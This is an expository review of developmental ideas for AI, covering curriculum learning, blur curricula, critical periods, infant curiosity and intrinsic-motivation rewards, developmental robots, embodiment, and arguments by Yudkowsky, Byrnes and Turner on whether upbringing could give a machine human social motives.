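Wu and colleagues ran this comparison on a larger scale, with more than 25,000 models and four collections of pictures. They measured a picture's difficulty by how reliably networks classified it when it wasn't in their training data. They then combined 180 pacing functions with each of the three orders. With so many attempts, the best curriculum would probably beat an average ordinary run by luck, so they gave ordinary training just as many attempts and compared the best results. When training ran for the normal length,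 no order had a reliable advantage, and even starting with the hardest pictures did about as well.

Starting with easy pictures helped when training was very short. It made no difference over 17,600 training steps (about 50 epochs), but it helped at 1,760 steps and helped most at 352 (about one epoch). It also helped by a large margin when the researchers scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels. But at two of the noise levels they examined, 20% and 60%, the best pacing functions in effect never introduced the mislabelled pictures, so the benefit there came from leaving those pictures out rather than from saving hard ones for later.

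Wu and colleagues also found that similar networks learn pictures in much the same order even when nobody arranges the pictures. Like Rohde and Plaut's networks, they seem to learn easy pictures before hard ones on their own.

### Ordering the text for a language model

Developers often train language models on so much text that they can't feasibly repeat it many times, and much of that text is messy. The two conditions in which Wu and colleagues found that a curriculum helped might therefore apply.

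*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters on ten billion tokens. Six copies of the model received the text from easiest to hardest, each by a different measure of difficulty, and a seventh received it in random order. With most of the measures, starting with easy text gave the model an early lead, but by the end of training the random-order model had caught up or was only slightly behind. When the measure was perplexity, the model began well but got worse later, perhaps because the text left for the end was noisy as well as difficult.

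*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar comparison using Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes. Models trained on any of three linguistic curricula went through the same phases of learning as models trained on randomly ordered text. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, but the difference was smaller in larger ones. Sorting the text by difficulty also partly sorted it by source, so even the effect in small models may not be due to difficulty.

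Two other studies found clearer effects. *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025) used articles that people had written in simple language as the easy material. Mixing them into the training text brought no overall improvement, but putting them before everyday articles improved the model's predictions, and putting them afterwards was harmful. More elaborate curricula, which matched the difficulty of the text to the model's growing competence, did no better than random order.

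In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) ordered text by its influence, an estimate of how much each training example affects a model's output. Models trained in this order scored more than ten percentage points higher on benchmarks than models trained in random order. This is the largest benefit among these studies, but it gives little support to ordering lessons as we would for a child, because calculating influence requires information from a model's training, and human judgments of how easy a text is don't predict influence well enough to replace it. Schoenegger and colleagues also note that ordering text by human ideas of difficulty has had limited success.

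### Lessons like a child's

Richard Diehl Martinez and colleagues tested several child-inspired curricula in the first BabyLM Challenge (2023), training on ten million words. They limited the model's early vocabulary, changed the order of the text, and added an easier task in which the model predicted a word's class instead of the exact word. None of these changes consistently beat their model without a curriculum, although some brought small gains on particular tests. Choosing the architecture and training settings carefully helped much more. Curricula generally did poorly in the rest of the competition too.

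One reason may be that the speech children hear isn't ordered by grammatical difficulty. In *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?* (2025), Güven, Rogers and Van Der Goot examined CHILDES, a large archive of conversations with children, and found no strong differences in syntax between age groups. Sorting the transcripts by the child's age therefore does little to put easy grammar first, which supports Elman's doubt that children receive staged sentences. Some of the curricula they tested helped on tests related to reading, but most of the improvement came from keeping only the sentences whose syntax the researchers could classify. As with the mislabelled pictures, choosing the material mattered more than ordering it. In *Active Curriculum Language Modeling over a Hybrid Pre-training Method* (2025), Fysikoudi, Loáiciga and Sayeed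 let a model choose its own next sentences, which also brought only small and mixed gains.

Speech to children might still be better teaching material than other text, whatever its order. Philip Huebner and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on English speech to children could learn grammar better than models trained on the same amount of text from sources such as Wikipedia. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in English, French and German. Across two training methods and three test sets of paired sentences, the models trained on Wikipedia did better in most cases.

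These tests can be unfair, because a model may do well only when the words in the test are common in its training text. Padovani and colleagues therefore designed a test that controls for how often the words occur in each collection. Speech to children still gave no advantage in learning grammar. It might help in ways that a test on transcripts can't detect, for example by holding a baby's attention or making words easier to pick out by ear.

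### Blurred pictures first

A newborn's eyesight is worse than 20/600, so a newborn must be closer than 20 feet to see detail that an adult with normal sight can see from 600 feet. In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues suggested that this blur may be useful because it forces the brain to combine information from a larger area. They found that face-recognition networks also combined information from a larger area, and performed better, if their training began with blurred pictures.

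In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to other objects. In their main experiments, they trained a network for 200 epochs on small pictures from ten categories. They blurred the pictures strongly for the first 13 epochs and half as much for the next 27. For the last 160, they blurred only a fifth of the pictures, so that the network wouldn't forget what it had learned from blurred ones. They then tested the network on clean pictures and on pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, snow and fog.

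| Training pictures | Errors on clean pictures | Errors on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp throughout | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| Blurred first, then mostly sharp | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| One-fifth blurred throughout | 6.18% | 18.02% |
| Blurred first, then only sharp | 20.21% | 23.52% |
| Sharp first, then increasingly blurred | 14.95% | 35.98% |

The blurred start reduced errors on damaged pictures by seven percentage points and raised them by about one point on clean ones. But blurring a fifth of the pictures throughout training, in no particular order, did only 0.44 points worse. In another of the researchers' comparisons, the same curriculum and type of network averaged 18.78% on damaged pictures. Results therefore vary between comparisons by more than the supposed benefit of the order, and most of the improvement seems to come from including blurred pictures at all.

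The opposite order did much worse, but it included blur in 187 of the 200 epochs, so the amount of blur rather than the order could be responsible. The trade-off was also worse for a deeper network trained on larger pictures from 100 categories. Starting with blurred pictures reduced its errors on damaged pictures from 51.86% to 49.03% but raised its errors on clean ones from 10.96% to 15.98%.

The network that went directly from blurred pictures to sharp ones had the strangest result, a 20.21% error rate on sharp pictures. If this holds up, it looks more like early damage that later training didn't repair than like forgetting, which is Raj and colleagues' explanation. The network saw only sharp pictures for its last 180 epochs, so forgetting how to recognise blurred ones wouldn't explain its errors on sharp ones.

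### Critical periods in networks

Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found that kittens with one eye kept closed early in life developed lasting poor vision in that eye, while adult cats given the same treatment did not. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2018), Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto looked for a similar effect in artificial networks. They blurred a network's training pictures for some number of epochs, then trained it on sharp ones for another 160. If the blur lasted beyond about the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error could be up to three times the normal level.

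The type of deficit mattered. Turning the early pictures upside down did no lasting harm, perhaps because they still contain all the fine edges and textures that a network's first layers need to learn. Achille and colleagues also found that the sensitivity of the network's output to changes in its weights rose quickly early in training and then fell, which they interpret as a loss of flexibility. Nobody had programmed the network to become less flexible with age, so a critical period can result from learning itself.

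Early blur also reduced accuracy on clean pictures in Raj and colleagues' experiments, although they present their curriculum as a challenge to this work. Their 40 epochs of blur ended around the time Achille and colleagues began to see serious damage.

Language allows a more direct comparison with people. Those who begin a second language after early childhood usually end up less proficient than those who begin earlier, while adults who stop using their first language usually keep most of it. In 2024, Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues tested whether language models show the same pattern by training them on pairs of languages and varying when the second one began. A late start didn't make the second language harder for the models to learn. Unlike most adults, the models also tended to lose their first language once training on it stopped.

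The researchers produced a more human pattern by adding a penalty partway through training for changing weights that were important to the first language. The models then kept more of the first language and learned the second less well. Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that learning a first language doesn't inevitably close a critical period, and that their results are consistent with an innate loss of flexibility in people. The results don't prove that people have such a loss, because brains differ from language models in many ways, and adults learn languages in different circumstances from children.

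Both sets of experiments can be right. A first language may prepare a network for a second because both have words, phrases and many of the same patterns. Blurred pictures, however, lack fine detail that the network will later need. On this view, whether an early experience does lasting harm depends on what it leaves out as well as when it happens.

### When a random order is good enough

The order of lessons measurably affects learning when training stops early, when the learner can't easily undo an early mistake, or when the material at one stage lacks something essential. Random order works about as well as a planned one when a network trains long enough on good material and continues to train on the full range of it. Most engineers can arrange those conditions, so they have little reason to copy the order in which children learn, especially if they can choose better material instead.

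A child's experiences can't be shuffled, and a ten-year-old can't start learning again with a newborn's brain. If human flexibility declines on an innate schedule, the order of experience may matter a great deal for a child, even though it matters little for most of these networks. Engineers who wanted the same effect in a machine would have to build in a decline in flexibility. They have a reason to hesitate, because in the experiments with second languages, the penalty that protected the first language also made the second harder to learn.

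## Choosing what to learn: curiosity, bodies and teachers

An engineer who plans a curriculum has to guess what will be easy for a machine to learn, and people often guess badly. Children avoid part of this problem by choosing much of what they learn from. A network trained on video from a child's head camera receives the results of the child's choices but makes none of its own. It can't turn to see where a ball went, pick the ball up to feel its weight, or hold it out to an adult who might name it.

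### What holds a baby's attention

Newborns already turn towards faces and voices. As infants gain control of their hands and legs, they can seek out much more, and they don't always want what adults offer. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out how hard it is to interest a baby in a particular toy when other things nearby, such as keys or a magazine, may be more fun.

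Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, tried to predict when a baby loses interest. In their first experiment, 42 infants aged seven and eight months watched animations of a patterned box that opened repeatedly, sometimes revealing a toy. The toy appeared almost every time in some animations, about half the time in others, and hardly ever in the rest. An eye tracker ended the animation once the infant had looked away for a second.

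The researchers used a simple statistical learner to calculate how surprising each event was. The learner starts with a probability of 1/2 that the toy will appear. If the toy has appeared n times in N openings, the probability that it will appear next is (n + 1)/(N + 2). The surprise, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability of whatever happens. After the toy has appeared four times out of four, for example, a fifth appearance has a probability of 5/6 and a surprise of 0.26 bits, while an empty box has a probability of 1/6 and a surprise of 2.58 bits.

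Infants were least likely to look away from events of about 1.25 bits, a probability of 42%, and more likely to look away from very predictable or very surprising ones. The effect was small and barely statistically significant. An event two standard deviations from the average made infants only about 23% more likely to look away. The effect was much larger in a second experiment, where 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes. When the statistical learner also tracked which toy tended to follow which, an equally unusual event made infants about four times as likely to look away.

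These results could help explain why babies prefer a new sight in some experiments and a familiar one in others, which has made studies like the drawbridge experiment hard to interpret. Babies should look longer at the more complex of two easy sights and the simpler of two hard ones. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites similar preferences for medium complexity in older children and adults. Earlier studies cited in *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* found that the preferred level also rises with age in infancy. We would expect this if babies look for things they are just able to learn, although improving eyesight might also explain it. Kidd and colleagues didn't test whether infants learned more from the events they preferred.

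### Rewarding error and rewarding progress

Engineers can give a machine something like this preference through intrinsic motivation, which means reward that the learner generates itself. The learner's total reward is usually r = r_ext + β × r_int, where r_ext comes from success at a task, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. Two common versions use the learner's own predictions:

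- **Prediction error:** r_int = (what happened − what the learner predicted)²
- **Learning progress:** r_int = earlier error − current error, for the same kind of situation

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both ideas to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

Suppose a robot can push either of two toys. One always rolls 8 centimetres, and the other jumps 5 centimetres to the left or right at random. The robot begins by predicting that neither will move. Each time it pushes the rolling toy, it corrects its prediction by half the error. For the jumping toy, "no movement" is already the best prediction on average, so the robot is always wrong by 5 centimetres.

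| Push | Predicted roll | Squared error, rolling toy | Progress, rolling toy | Squared error, jumping toy | Progress, jumping toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 64 | – | 25 | – |
| 2 | 4 cm | 16 | 48 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 cm | 4 | 12 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 cm | 1 | 3 | 25 | 0 |

If the reward is prediction error, the robot pushes the rolling toy once and gets a reward of 64. Another push would give only 16, while the jumping toy gives 25 every time, so the robot switches to the jumping toy and never goes back, although it still expects the rolling toy to move only half as far as it does. If the reward is progress, the rolling toy gives 48, then 12, then 3, and the jumping toy gives nothing. The robot learns almost exactly how far the toy rolls, and then the reward falls close to zero, so it has a reason to try something else.

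Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because a screen full of random static would hold an error-seeking learner's attention forever. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), programs rewarded only for prediction error learned to play many Atari games. But when the researchers put a TV in a maze and let the programs change its channels, learning slowed drastically, though some programs eventually reached the goal consistently in long runs. A weak learner can have the same trouble in a world without randomness, because its prediction errors stay high on anything it can't learn.

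Progress is harder to measure than error. A robot that turns from the jumping toy (error 25) to the half-learned rolling toy (error 4) seems to improve by 21 without having learned anything, so it must compare errors only within the same kind of situation. Single measurements also fluctuate. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) therefore train a second network to predict how large the error used to be in a given situation, and they reward the difference between that prediction and the current error, on a logarithmic scale. They report that their program explored more of a maze and scored higher in Atari games than earlier methods, but they describe the noisy-TV problem as still open. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) studies the problem in a grid of 900 squares. Half of them display 200 new random binary digits at every visit, so even the best possible prediction there has an error of √200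 × 0.5, or about 7.07.

### A robot on a play mat

Oudeyer and his colleagues based their robot's curiosity on progress in prediction. Their program divides the robot's experience into regions, each with its own predictor and record of errors. Before acting, the robot samples possible actions and usually picks the one from the region where errors have recently fallen fastest. It sometimes acts at random, which lets it discover new possibilities.

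The first test of the program used a simulated robot and a toy that reacted to the robot's sounds. Some sounds made the toy move at random, some made it jump to the robot, and others made it stop, so that its distance from the robot depended on how the robot moved its wheels. The robot soon concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it, which were easy to predict. Once it could predict their effect, it moved on to the harder sounds that stopped the toy, and it largely avoided those with random effects. In 100 repetitions of the test, it learned to predict the effect of the stopping sounds about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that chose its actions at random, and its final errors were slightly smaller.

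In the playground experiment, a Sony AIBO robot dog lay on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite and another it could hit. It could turn its head, bite and strike with a leg, but it had no information about which action suited which toy. Its sensors told it only whether it could see an object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. In one run, it passed through these phases:

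1. It acted at random, then spent a while just looking around.
2. It bit in all directions, then struck in all directions.
3. It watched one of the toys go in and out of view as it moved its head.
4. It bit the toy that it could bite.
5. It hit the toy that it could hit.

Each run took many hours, so the researchers trained a program to imitate the robot's surroundings and ran the experiment another 200 times in simulation. The robot went through a period of repeated successful biting in every run, and a period of successful hitting in 78% of them. In 34%, it looked around first, then misdirected both its bites and its hits before finding the right target.

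The experiment shows that rewarding progress can produce a sensible order of learning without a lesson plan, though the designers gave the robot a lot of help. It already had movements for biting and hitting, and the toys carried patterns that were easy for it to see. Looking had two adjustable settings, biting three and hitting four, and the robot usually took up the actions in that order. The toys also returned to their original state after every action, which made their behaviour much easier to learn.

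### Curiosity and commands

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) added language in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*. Herald Business reported that the work, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. The simulated robot resembles a small truck with a crane and has a 16-by-16-pixel camera and 16 touch sensors. It receives commands such as "push red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five objects make 180 possible commands. The researchers trained the robot on 60 of them and tested it on the other 120.

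The robot earned a reward for carrying out the command, another for varied movement, and a third for curiosity. A simulated tutor also named any goal the robot achieved, even if it was the wrong one. In the full version of the experiment, curiosity covered the tutor's words as well as sight, touch and the position of the arm. An action could therefore earn a reward because it made the tutor say something informative.

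After 60,000 trials, robots with full curiosity succeeded at 85.1% of the untrained commands, compared with 41% for robots without it. Robots without curiosity reached 80.8% after twice as much training, so curiosity roughly halved the training needed but wasn't necessary for learning to combine words in new ways. With a smaller vocabulary that allowed only 48 commands, a third of them used in training, success on new commands fell to 29%, perhaps because the robots met each word in too few combinations.

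The robot received its curiosity reward for information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the robot's internal estimate of its situation. Herald Business incorrectly described the reward as points for wrong predictions. Information gain also differs from learning progress, because a random screen could keep changing the estimate without improving the robot's predictions.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. The robot had to go near the green pole when told "watch magenta pillar", and watch the magenta pillar when told to go near the green pole. Nine of the ten robots showed a U-shaped curve on these commands: success rose, fell and then rose above its earlier level. Children do something similar when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. Halfway through training, a robot's internal code for "watch magenta pillar" lay among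 the other "watch" commands, as if the robot had applied the general rule too widely. By the end, the code had moved to the group for going near things. When the two commands kept their normal meanings, all ten robots improved steadily.

The U-shaped curve is a real similarity to children, but it is weak evidence about curiosity, because neural networks that learned English past tenses in the 1980s and 1990s also produced it without any intrinsic reward. Final performance on the swapped commands ranged from 5% to 90%, with an average of 51%. Tinker and colleagues acknowledge that 60,000 trials is slow. A child who heard one command a minute for 12 hours a day would need almost three months to hear that many, for a language of only 17 words and phrases. The researchers suggest giving the robot some basic perception and movement first, and letting it ask for help.

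### Watching, acting and switching between them

A toddler with a new toy may shake it, watch another child use it, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and think. Dupoux and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, proposed an architecture in March 2026 that would let a machine move between such activities by itself. It has three parts:

- **System A** learns by observation. It builds compact descriptions of the world and predicts what will happen next, as networks trained on video do.
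- **System B** learns by action. It tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to reach goals, as in reinforcement learning.
- **System M** is a controller that decides which system runs, what information it receives, and whether it learns from it.

System A, which learns by observation, and System B, which learns by trial and error, make up for each other's weaknesses. Trial and error is far too slow when a body can move in hundreds of ways, but A can narrow the possibilities and predict the results of an action before B tries it. A system that only observes can't choose its own data and struggles to tell causes from coincidences. B can help by turning the head towards something informative, or by pushing an object to see what happens.

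System M monitors a few simple signals, such as uncertainty, prediction error, low energy, pain, or someone looking straight at the learner, and never handles raw pictures or movements. It uses these signals to choose how the other parts are connected. In sleep, for instance, it would shut off the senses and muscles and feed Systems A and B from memory. The rules for choosing would stay fixed for life, and an outer loop like evolution would have to find them. In present-day AI, engineers do System M's job when they train a language model to predict text and then switch to reinforcement learning.

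People can learn new ways of learning, for example at school, which seems to count against a fixed controller. Dupoux and colleagues answer that a fixed rule can send an adult's words or gestures to the learning systems, which can then acquire almost anything. The controller would still have to recognise when to do this, but crude cues may be enough, as they seem to be for newborns' preference for faces.

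This is still a proposal, which Dupoux and colleagues call a blueprint. Researchers have combined A and B in restricted settings. MuZero, for example, learned to predict and plan in board games and video games. Other programs perform small parts of M's function, such as choosing which memories to replay or how long to plan before acting. Oudeyer's robot also performed one of these functions by changing activities when its progress slowed. Nobody has put them all into one learner, and Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous, broad learning is probably decades away.

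### How far developmental robots have got

Developmental robotics tries to reproduce the course of an infant's learning in a robot. Stefik and Price favour this approach in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023), but judged that its projects had not yet fully reached the level of a two-year-old who doesn't speak fluently. They illustrate the gap with a toddler who sees his father walking to a cupboard with his arms full of presents, and runs to open the door. To do that, the child has to work out where his father is going, that he needs both hands, and that his plan will fail without help.

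More recent work gives little reason to change that judgement. In *Baby Sophia*, Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated infant to touch its own body and watch its hands, as human babies do in their first months. They say it learned through curiosity alone, without outside supervision. However, one reward was given directly for following its hands with its gaze, so the designers had partly chosen the behaviour in advance.

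The Okinawa robot comes closer to a two-year-old in one respect, because it can follow a new combination of familiar words. But it doesn't speak, and all it can do in its arena of coloured shapes is carry out commands.

Infant simulators also commonly leave out other people, as Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026) observe in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*. Their simulator adds an adult body that can hold and soothe the simulated infant, and software that records whether each touch came from the infant itself, the adult or the surroundings. The adult replays interactions between real people, so it doesn't react to the infant. A simulated caregiver that reacted would be much harder to build.

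### Learning from other people

Copying someone takes more than watching them. A child sees an adult's arm from the outside and has to produce the movement with a smaller arm, without seeing which muscles the adult uses. The child can either work out what the adult is trying to achieve and reach the same result in its own way, or learn which of its own movements correspond to the adult's. Robotics engineers often avoid the problem by having a person steer the robot by remote control, so the example already consists of the robot's own movements. This works, but a person has to steer the robot through every new skill.

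Infants seem to use both solutions. In a 2002 experiment, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own heads. When she was holding a blanket around herself with both hands, only 21% did, and the others used a hand. Gergely and his colleagues concluded that infants copy an odd method only if the adult seems to have chosen it. Markus Paulus and colleagues later proposed that the free-handed version was easier to copy because the adult steadied herself with her hands on the table, as an infant has to do.

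Children also learn many things without copying. They crawl before they walk, although the adults around them don't crawl. Similarly, *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019) points out that imitation can't explain why infants explore sounds systematically, since adults don't do this. Curiosity might explain it, and the review describes an experiment in which a curious robot learned both to act on objects and to get vocal replies from another robot.

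Children also influence what adults teach them. Katarina Begus, Teodora Gliga and Victoria Southgate found in 2014 that 16-month-olds were better at learning what to do with an object if they had pointed at it first. In 2016, Louise Goupil, Margaux Romand-Monnier and Sid Kouider had 20-month-olds remember where an experimenter had hidden a toy. Infants who could turn to a parent for help did so more often when the task was hard or impossible. If an infant asks when it doesn't know the answer, a short reply can teach it far more than the same words at a random time.

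A language model can get corrections from a teacher model, as some BabyLM entries did, but its developers decide when and how. Dupoux and colleagues point out that people also decide which sources current systems should trust, whereas children learn more readily from someone who has proved reliable. A machine that chose its own teachers would need a way to judge them, and probably a drive to pay attention to people. That drive might influence its values as well as its knowledge.

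### Whether the learner needs a body

Turing doubted that his child machine would need legs, and he thought it might manage without eyes. At the end of his 1950 paper, he left open whether it was better to teach a machine an abstract activity such as chess or to give it the best sense organs available and teach it to speak English. He suggested that researchers try both.

The classic evidence for the importance of movement comes from kittens. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked around, pulling the other in a basket, so the two saw much the same things. Later, the kittens that had walked stretched out their paws when they approached a surface and avoided a steep drop. The kittens that had ridden did not, though they caught up within days once they could walk freely. Infants who practised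 reaching with sticky mittens likewise became sensitive to the goals of other people's reaching.

Both experiments show that acting can teach something that watching doesn't. But they concern the link between sight and movement, so they don't show that general intelligence requires a body. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, many of whom never crawl or walk, usually develop normal intelligence. These children aren't passive, though, since they can still choose where to look and get other people to move things for them.

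Acting doesn't require a physical body. A program that plays a game or tests its own code can change something and observe the result. Text also contains reports of what happened when people intervened in the world, so a system can learn about many causes just by reading. Dupoux and colleagues describe robots that get much of their competence from large models trained passively on pictures and text. How well this method works suggests that a system can acquire useful knowledge of the physical world without a body.

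The networks that learned from children's head-camera video are weaker evidence against the need for a body, because a child with a body had chosen what they saw. Researchers could use robots to separate the value of acting from the value of well-chosen data. They could train one robot on another's recordings, much as the kitten in the basket saw what the walking kitten saw. If the robot trained on recordings learned just as much as the one that made them, the benefit of having a body would lie in the data it collects, and a machine without one could get that benefit from someone else's recordings.

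## Whether upbringing can give a machine human motives

People who want to raise an AI system like a child often expect that if its developers treat it kindly and teach it well, it will grow up to care about people, as most well-treated children do. But children may become kind partly because they are born with drives that respond to kindness, and a machine may have no such drives.

### The lever and the machinery

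Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) argues against the hope that a loving upbringing would give a machine human motives. The title comes from a science fiction show in which a captain takes the lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids and uses it to make his own ship do the same. In reality the lever would do nothing, because the machinery it controls is still on the alien ship. Yudkowsky thinks a loving upbringing is like that lever. We notice it because it varies from family to family, but we overlook the inherited machinery that responds to it because every child has it.

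Yudkowsky supports this with a point from evolutionary biology. Growing thick fur only in cold weather takes more genetic instructions than growing it all the time, because the animal must also sense cold and grow fur in response. Someone who watched the fur grow might still attribute it entirely to the weather. Yudkowsky thinks children likewise return kindness for kindness because evolution gave them that response. He adds that children don't always respond to their surroundings by imitating them. For example, children who grow up hearing a mixture of languages without a consistent grammar develop a language that has one.

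He then imagines a program whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. That goal would stay the same however lovingly parents raised the program. Its programmers could try to build in a child's response to love, but he thinks it would be easier to build in kindness directly, and nobody knew how to do either.

Animals raised by people provide some evidence. In 2005, József Topál and colleagues reported that 16-week-old dogs behaved differently towards their owner than towards a stranger, as attached infants do, while hand-raised wolves of the same age did not. In 2022, Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues did find this difference in hand-raised wolves at 23 weeks, so the two species may be more alike than the first study suggested. Wolves are also much more like humans than a computer program is, so these findings may not apply to machines.

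Yudkowsky's argument shows that kind treatment can't be enough for every possible machine. It is less convincing when he assumes that programmers would have to write the machine's response to that treatment line by line. That was a natural assumption in 2008, but a machine might also learn the response.

### How a social drive might work

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, proposes dividing the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with random connections and learns during a person's lifetime. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that the genes specify. It supplies the drives and sends the reward signals that make pain bad and food good when we are hungry.

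Byrnes separates drives from desires in *Social drives 1*. A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so became attractive in itself. Nobody is born wanting world peace, because a newborn has no concept of it, but inborn rewards can make the idea attractive later.

The claim that the cortex starts with random connections is probably too strong, since retinal waves shape the visual system before birth. But Byrnes's main problem would remain even if the cortex had a good deal of inborn structure. Suppose you realise from the wording of a message that a friend is upset. Your cortex represents this with a pattern of activity that depends on everything you have learned about her and about language. A circuit in the hypothalamus has no inborn way to interpret that pattern, yet the thought makes you feel bad. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, and he proposes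 a solution in several steps:

1. Crude detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. They switch on a signal that means roughly "another person".
2. A predictor learns which thoughts tend to accompany this signal. After that, a thought can switch the signal on when nobody else is in the room.
3. Another predictor learns to connect your own conscious feelings with the state of your body, such as a feeling of stress with real physical arousal. It learns only while you are paying attention to your own body.
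4. When you notice someone, the "another person" signal draws your attention away from your body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that is active in your cortex at that moment is probably one you associate with the other person. If your boss seems stressed, the predictor responds much as it would to your own stress.
5. The hypothalamus and brainstem receive the predictor's output together with the "another person" signal. The combination means that someone else has the feeling.
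6. If that person is a friend, their pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is unpleasant. If they are an enemy, it is the other way round.

A rough formula for the last step is reward = a × f × p. The value p is how much pleasure the other person seems to feel (negative for displeasure), f runs from +1 for a friend to −1 for an enemy, and a is arousal, or how much the encounter matters to you. If your boss seems unhappy (p = −2), you get on well (f = 1) and the meeting matters a lot (a = 3), the reward is −6. If the unhappy person is instead a neighbour and the encounter matters less (a = 1), the reward is −2. Byrnes doesn't use numbers like these, and he thinks the real effect of arousal is more complicated than multiplication.

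The same circuit could also explain why we want other people to like us. It reacts strongly when someone makes eye contact or calls to us, and at such moments that person is usually thinking about us. Byrnes therefore divides its rewards into four kinds:

| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to like and admire you |
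| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Even sympathy can have bad effects. If another person's suffering upsets you, you can get relief by helping, but also by looking away or deciding that the person doesn't matter. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval is part of the reason people don't always look away. A machine with a perfect copy of human sympathy but no other human motives might therefore behave worse than a person.

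Byrnes is sure about the two-part brain, the detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the shift of attention. He considers the circuit for friends and enemies much more speculative. He doesn't know exactly where the "another person" signal is, and he has only a partial idea of how the brain decides who counts as a friend. In *Challenges for safe and beneficial brain-like AGI*, he says he has no good answer for which rewards would lead to a desire for revenge or a sense of fairness.

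Evidence from rodents gives some support to this kind of account. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an earlier article in which Byrnes set out the problem, points to groups of neurons in the rodent hypothalamus that control innate social reactions. Rats also free other rats from a trap, but only if they are on friendly terms with them. Byrnes concedes, though, that a rat could do this without sensing what the other rat feels. It might simply find the squeak of a happy rat rewarding. His proposal is a plausible way to build a social drive, but nobody has shown that the human brain contains all of its parts.

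### What genes can't point to

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, started from a similar problem in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose engineers want to build an AI system that values trees. They expect it to learn what a tree is, but before training they can't predict which connections will encode the concept. So they can't write a program in advance that reads how many trees the system believes there are.

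Turner thinks the same difficulty applies to genes. The concept of death probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. He draws the same conclusion about thoughts of one's family, of cheating on a partner, or of another person's status. Genes can specify circuits that respond to the senses, because signals from the eye, for example, arrive by a predictable route. An inborn circuit could detect a cute face and trigger a reward. Turner concludes that most human values must come from fairly simple circuits like this one, combined with general ways of learning.

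Concepts might still develop in the same relative positions in every brain, and a circuit could then locate the concept of a person by its position. Turner answered that people born blind also care about other people, although their brains are organised so differently that such a circuit would miss the concept. He allowed that evolution might have found another method. By judgement rather than calculation, he first put the chance of this below 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, then lowered it to 3% after reading about old debates on animal instinct.

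Byrnes and Turner both think that genes supply simple detectors and rewards from which learning builds the rest, and that we don't inherit detectors for complicated thoughts. On either account, loving parents couldn't make a paperclip program care about them. They differ mainly in how much specifically social machinery they expect. Byrnes proposes a circuit with several parts that evolved for dealing with other people, while Turner emphasises general learning and simple rewards.

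Readers of Turner's article raised two good objections. One was that an inborn circuit can roughly recognise a concept while it is still forming, and the learned version then takes over. Imprinting may work this way. An inborn circuit that responds to any large thing moving nearby would explain why chicks sometimes become attached to a human. Turner replied that a chick can see its parent, so imprinting doesn't show that genes can locate an abstract concept such as being cheated.

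The other objection was that animals had systems for regulating hunger, fear and mating before they had a cortex. If the cortex learns partly by predicting the states of the body, each concept becomes connected to these older systems as it forms. For instance, the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon is enough to produce physical fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but he wanted evidence that the connection extends to abstract concepts.

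Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that behaviour genetics also counts against Turner's view, because people's values are partly heritable. But heritability measures how far genetic differences explain differences between people, so values can be heritable even if no gene specifies them. For example, two people's values may differ because one person's genes make approval more rewarding. A commenter on Miller's article estimated that describing our inborn reward circuits would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. This fits the small size of the genome, although the figures are only guesses.

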